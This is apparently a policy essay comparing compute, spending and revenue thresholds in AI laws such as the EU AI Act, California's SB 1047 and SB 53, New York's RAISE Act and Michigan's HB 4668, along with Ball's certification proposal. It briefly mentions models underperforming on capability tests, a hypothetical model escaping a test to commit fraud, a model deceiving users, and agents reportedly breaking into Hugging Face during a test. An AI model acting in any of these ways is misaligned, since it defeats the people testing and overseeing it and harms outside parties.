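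The opposite mistake, covering ordinary models, is easiest to see in Europe, where the threshold is 10^25. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above it and another 22 that might be. The 33 came from only twelve developers, but they included models well behind the frontier. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B was above the threshold, while the far more capable reasoning model o1-mini was probably below it. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

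The counts of models above 10^26 are smaller and less certain. The first to pass that figure, by Epoch AI's estimate, was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked Biden's order. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 projection ranged from 61 in the slowest scenario to 528 in the fastest.

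Outsiders cannot easily check the projection, because companies often keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI sometimes infers it from test scores, but its estimates for models with known compute were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In a summary with data from July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The growth of the largest runs seems to have paused in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributed this to a shortage of chips and the cheaper gains from reasoning methods, and Josh You of Epoch AI expected no new run of 10^27 until 2027. During the pause, the more serious problem with a 10^26 threshold was that it missed capable models. As new data centres make larger runs possible, the threshold will cover ordinary models more often, but it will be no better at identifying capable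 models that are cheap to train.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, called compute a "very crude proxy for risk". In their account, more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but each link is imperfect. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), they therefore wanted compute to serve only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold would trigger notification and testing, and the test results would determine most of the developer's further obligations. The Institute for Law & AI's article on compute thresholds also defends them as an initial filter that regulators should update.

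They argue that regulators have no better place to start. Capability tests come later, and a company might deliberately make its model underperform on them. "Effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for efficiency gains, would follow capability more closely, but regulators would have to agree on a benchmark and might need to see trade secrets.

Other laws also set thresholds that look arbitrary when applied to cases just on either side. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, and a platform with 44 million is hardly different. But 45 million is about a tenth of the EU's population, while 10^26 has no comparable basis.

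The defence works well against the complaint about ordinary models. If crossing the threshold means only a report and some tests, the developer of a harmless model bears little burden, and the model can then be excused from further scrutiny. The defence works less well against the complaint about o1-mini and DeepSeek-V3, because models that the threshold wrongly leaves out are never tested, so the tests cannot correct the mistake. The AI Act partly solves this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold, a power that SB 1047 did not include.

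Heim and Koessler also recommended counting only pre-training compute, since later training usually made up about 1 per cent of the total. Their final examples date from July 2024, and two months later o1 showed how much later training could do. They expected that improvements after pre-training would not let models skip several generations, and this still looks right. OpenAI historically used about a hundred times more compute for each new generation of GPT, so a tenfold saving is worth half a generation. But a saving of that size can keep a model below a legal threshold even when it is as capable as models above it.

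### Attempts at repair

An early version of SB 1047, which Rinehart discussed for AEI in May 2024, also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This clause would have covered efficient models trained with less compute, but nobody knew of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 to compare them with. It would also have covered more developers every year. If efficiency triples annually, matching the hypothetical 2024 model would take about 10^24 operations by 2028. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, that training run would cost less than a million dollars.

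Legislators dropped the clause and added the $100 million cost floor, which had the opposite effect. Heim and Koessler estimate, on optimistic assumptions, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so the floor might have been the stricter condition from the start. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. If that continued until 2030, a developer could buy roughly 1.5 × 10^27 operations, fifteen times the bill's compute threshold, without reaching the floor.

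Hooker proposed setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year, and using an index of several risk measures instead of compute alone. A percentile would keep up with the frontier without new legislation. But it would always cover some models, even in a year when every model was safe, and developers could not be sure before training where the threshold would fall.

Most drafters have relied on officials to change the number. Biden's order required the Commerce Secretary to update it regularly, and California's SB 53 provides for a yearly review. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. Better algorithms make a given amount of compute more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the number. But cheaper hardware only lets more companies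 afford that amount, as Heim and Koessler noted, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to spare small firms.

They thought officials should review the American threshold at least every couple of months. In July 2026, almost two years after the AI Act entered into force, the European threshold was still 10^25, though the Commission lists it as under review. If the compute used for frontier models grew fivefold a year, it would have increased about twenty-fivefold in those two years.

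## What would the critics use instead, and what have legislators chosen?

Neither Ball nor Thierer proposed a better number to replace ageing thresholds. Thierer wanted to rely on existing law. Ball mostly did too at first, but by 2025 he thought existing law would not be enough.

In his April 2024 post on Hyperdimensional, Ball also proposed that the government help developers who wanted guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would speed up work on voluntary standards for safety and performance. An agency such as CISA, which handles federal cybersecurity, would set out good practice for red-teaming.

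A year later Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argued that punishing misuse afterward was not enough. If criminals can use AI agents to commit ten thousand frauds in a day, the police have to investigate every fraud, while the developer may have had little obligation to prevent any. He thought it unjust to leave that whole burden to the government and the taxpayer.

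### Private certification

Under Ball's plan, a legislature would set up a public commission to license private bodies, which would write safety and security standards for AI developers. A developer could apply to the body of its choice for certification and accept yearly audits. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models could not sue it for compensation under tort law. A fraud victim, for example, could still sue the fraudster, but not the certified company whose model the fraudster had used.

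A developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private body could withdraw it if the developer broke the standards. Civil rights and consumer protection statutes would still apply, and a company would still be liable for what its systems did while it was running them itself. Ball gave the example of an OpenAI model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding strangers, and thought the company should probably be liable. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and certification would not have protected the company from a tort claim over the break-in.

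Ball preferred several private bodies to one government regulator because he expected a single regulator to attract lobbyists. Lawyers, doctors and teachers whose work AI threatened could press it to slow the technology down, or to require that a licensed professional check the output. Competing bodies could also try different methods and keep costs low. But developers might all choose the most lenient one. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every company that body had certified would then lose its protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. A careful company would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. However, the commission might hesitate to impose so broad a penalty on a body that had certified half the industry.

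Under the plan, the public would also give up some rights to sue. Ball argued that courts were a poor place to write the first rules for frontier AI because judges and juries have no particular expertise in it, and only about half the money paid out in tort cases reaches the victims. He compared AI to the telephone network, whose owners are not liable when somebody uses a phone to commit fraud. The comparison is imperfect because AI, unlike a telephone line, can help plan the fraud. Ball allowed for a weaker version in which the protection from lawsuits would stop above a certain level of damage, such as $500 million.

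The scheme needs no compute threshold because developers would decide for themselves whether to join. But a company would join only if it feared lawsuits more than it disliked audits. A start-up with few assets has little to lose in court, and a foreign developer may be beyond the reach of American courts. Ball knew that no system would cover everyone and aimed for "a modicum of order".

A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would make a similar trade but keep a threshold. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of compute. If they publish a safety protocol and meet other conditions, they would be exempt from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly.

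### A threshold for companies

Ball wanted compulsory rules to apply to firms instead of models. He and Ramakrishnan developed this entity-based approach in July 2025 and included sample wording for a statute. A "covered frontier developer" would be anyone who had spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. Covered research meant work on training models with broad data to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person or better. They offered the $1 billion figure as an example and said legislators could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

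Their main analogy was with finance. American law regulates drugs largely product by product, because a drug takes years to develop and seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Much of banking law applies to the bank as a whole, because banks change their products constantly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. A deployed AI system is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on continuing work by the developer, such as monitoring for attacks and fixing new weaknesses.

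Rules for companies could deal with dangers that do not come from any single model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each trained with too little compute to reach the threshold.

They could also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model, which matter when developers update their models every few weeks. A company would report at regular intervals, and again before a major decision, rather than for each new model. Its reports would cover any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found.

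Ball and Ramakrishnan were wary of a trigger based directly on dangerous capabilities, although this sounds like the most sensible test. If the law applied only once a developer had found that its model was dangerous, developers would have a reason not to check.

Ball and Ramakrishnan noted that an entity-based trigger could come with light or heavy regulation, from public disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. They did not choose between these, partly because they might disagree with each other, but they thought some meaningful transparency requirements were "prudent and warranted". This goes further than Thierer's principle, because a company would have to disclose its risks before anyone had shown harm.

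### The Texas example

Ball and Ramakrishnan also explained why they did not propose regulating the uses of AI instead. They pointed to HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. Its basic framework had appeared in at least a dozen states. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk-management plans and impact assessments for any AI system that made decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services.

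The difficulty was the bill's broad definition of "decision", which included small choices leading to a larger one. When an employer advertises a job on social media, an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, the employer might have had to write an impact assessment for posting it, or even for drafting the job description with a chatbot. Their example was a small business, which weakens it because the bill exempted small businesses, but a larger employer would still have faced the problem.

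The bill supports Hammond's point about how broad use-based laws are. Under it, companies would also have faced questions about the inner workings of AI systems that even specialists struggle to answer. It would have done little about a model that deceives its users, since those users would not know anything was wrong.

### Testing the billion-dollar trigger

The main weakness of a spending trigger, as DeepSeek shows, is that a capable developer could stay below it. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, the operations that trained DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $2.3 million, so a company could repeat that training run every day for a year for less than $1 billion. Salaries and experiments would add to the bill, but the total could plainly remain under the limit. The entity-based trigger would cover o1-mini, because the rules would apply to everything OpenAI builds, but it does not solve the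 problem of cheap, capable models from smaller companies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accepted this. They wrote that if models well behind the frontier gained the ability to make biological weapons, rules for the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they had no "very good answer" for the rest. They favoured spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models. They thought strict limits on who could possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries.

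Their definition of research spending is also open to dispute. Suppose a laboratory spends $700 million on training and experiments, and $400 million on a data centre that its researchers and customers will share for several years. Whether it has passed $1 billion depends on how much of the data centre counts as research, and in which year. Ball and Ramakrishnan objected that compute thresholds invite similar disputes over synthetic data and failed training runs. But officials are more familiar with accounting questions, and the dispute would not matter for a company that spends many times the limit.

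A company might try to stay under the limit by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat connected companies as one. They also thought evasion would be easy to spot, with only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

They also expected a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold. That is doubtful if frontier budgets keep growing. When training compute grows fivefold a year and each dollar buys 49 per cent more of it, the cost of a frontier training run grows by a factor of

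5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4

At that rate, a company that spent $100 million would pass $1 billion in just under two years. Total research budgets may not grow as fast as the cost of the largest run, but a fixed dollar threshold can go out of date too. That would do less damage than an outdated compute threshold, because a developer with a billion-dollar research budget can afford to write safety reports even if it is no longer at the frontier.

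### Which trigger spares small firms?

Defenders of compute thresholds claim the same advantage. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from October 2024, called them the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. It argued that if regulators instead tested directly for dangers that models did not yet pose but soon might, such as real help with a biological weapon, every developer would have to run expensive tests on every new model, which many start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford. With a compute threshold as a first filter, only a handful of developers would have to run the tests.

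This argument is a good reply to anyone who wants the law to be based only on "actual risks", because somebody has to decide which models to test for those risks. It also works against a threshold based on the number of users, which nobody can count until after release. It is weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, because their trigger is also a filter that is easy to apply and spares start-ups.

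Transformer's argument also depends on a threshold that "slowly rises over time". If nobody raised it, a threshold of 10^26 would eventually reach small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of that size costs $70 million. If chips kept improving at the recent rate, that cost would fall to between $6 million and $7 million by 2030. Legislators can exempt small firms by adding a second condition based on company size, as California did in 2025.

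### From the veto to SB 53

Governor Newsom seemed to reject compute thresholds altogether when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, said a key question was whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computations or on its actual risks. He warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

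Some of this resembles Ball's criticism, but it implies a kind of law Ball did not want. A law that covered small models and considered where people used them would be much broader than SB 1047. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi and thought the veto was a mistake, did not believe Newsom had rejected the bill for being too narrow. Weeks earlier, the governor had worried about its chilling effect. Mowshowitz praised Ball, who had opposed the bill, for seeing the danger in what might replace it. Ball had pointed out that anyone seeking a state contract in California already had to document every use of generative AI, and called this "no way to run a civilized economy".

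A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold he had questioned. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

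Smaller frontier developers have fewer obligations. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), they too must publish a report on each frontier model, with basic facts such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, but no developer needs permission to release a model.

This is close to a hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan had described two months earlier as "well worth considering". In their version, the law would cover any company that trained a single model above 10^26 and perhaps also met a minimum level of spending, and the duties would apply to the company's conduct, not just to that model. California chose revenue instead of spending, so a laboratory that had raised several billion dollars from investors but had nothing to sell would count as large under Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger but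 not under California's.

The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* gave SB 53 qualified approval. It welcomed the law's use of disclosure instead of technical mandates and pre-approval, and considered it a better first step than SB 1047. Brookings, a more centrist think tank, also described SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules without halting the technology's development, which is much the same purpose Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind.

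Reason Foundation's main worry was that the threshold would go out of date, since algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. California's technology department can recommend a new definition each year, but the legislature has to adopt it. At Reason's rate, a developer in December 2026, 14 months after Newsom signed the law, would need about 5.5 × 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 at the time of signing. At Epoch AI's faster estimate of tenfold a year, the developer would need about 7 × 10^24.

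Reason also feared that the quarterly summaries large developers must file, even when nothing has changed, would become "bureaucratic sludge", a concern that a different trigger would not address.

### New York and Michigan

New York has moved towards California's model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. An earlier version used compute to define large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

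| Law or proposal | What brings a developer under it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A model above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Signed September 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same two tests | In force from January 2027 |
| HB 4668 (Michigan) | $5 million of compute for one model, and $100 million for all models in 12 months | Bill; sent back to committee in September 2025 |
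| Ball and Ramakrishnan | More than $1 billion a year on AI research | Proposal |

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* settles one of the disputes about what counts as training by including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the compute total, along with the original run. The definition does not mention synthetic data or inference. Many of the duties concern the company more than the model. Large developers must explain how they protect unreleased weights, govern themselves internally and manage the risks of using their own models in-house. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

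The attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement about its ownership and contacts and paid its share of the new oversight office's costs. Market-oriented critics are likely to dislike this requirement more than the threshold. It creates a list of companies that may operate and a regulator that they fund, though it is not the licensing that Ball feared, because the office does not have to approve the model.

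Michigan's bill comes closest of these to a pure spending trigger. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) sets no number of operations and values a developer's compute at current cloud prices. It would require safety protocols, a public report every 90 days and a yearly outside audit. The bill went back to committee in September 2025, the last action listed in LegiPlex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session*. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in the state, predicted that it and a companion bill on criminal penalties would drive AI development away, probably to China or elsewhere in Asia. Measuring compute in dollars instead of operations did not make the audits and protocols more acceptable to these critics.

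### Congress and the states

Ball titled his January 2026 update on state AI law *The AI Patchwork Emerges*. Two months later, New York's amendment removed one difference between the two largest frontier laws, but states can still set their own rules, which was part of Thierer's complaint to Congress in 2025.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft federal bill that addresses this complaint. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that it would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft does not directly cover most companies that only use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition*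 (2026).

Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended this division, with duties for the largest developers and few for everyone else. The draft offers Thierer less, because it would replace state burdens with a federal one that applies before any harm has occurred. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

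A separate House bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, had followed by July. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thought it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing them. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that at the end of November Congress was still considering a federal "floor", a minimum standard that states could exceed. The technology industry wanted a single national rulebook instead, but had already lost fights over the issue in the Senate and in Connecticut.
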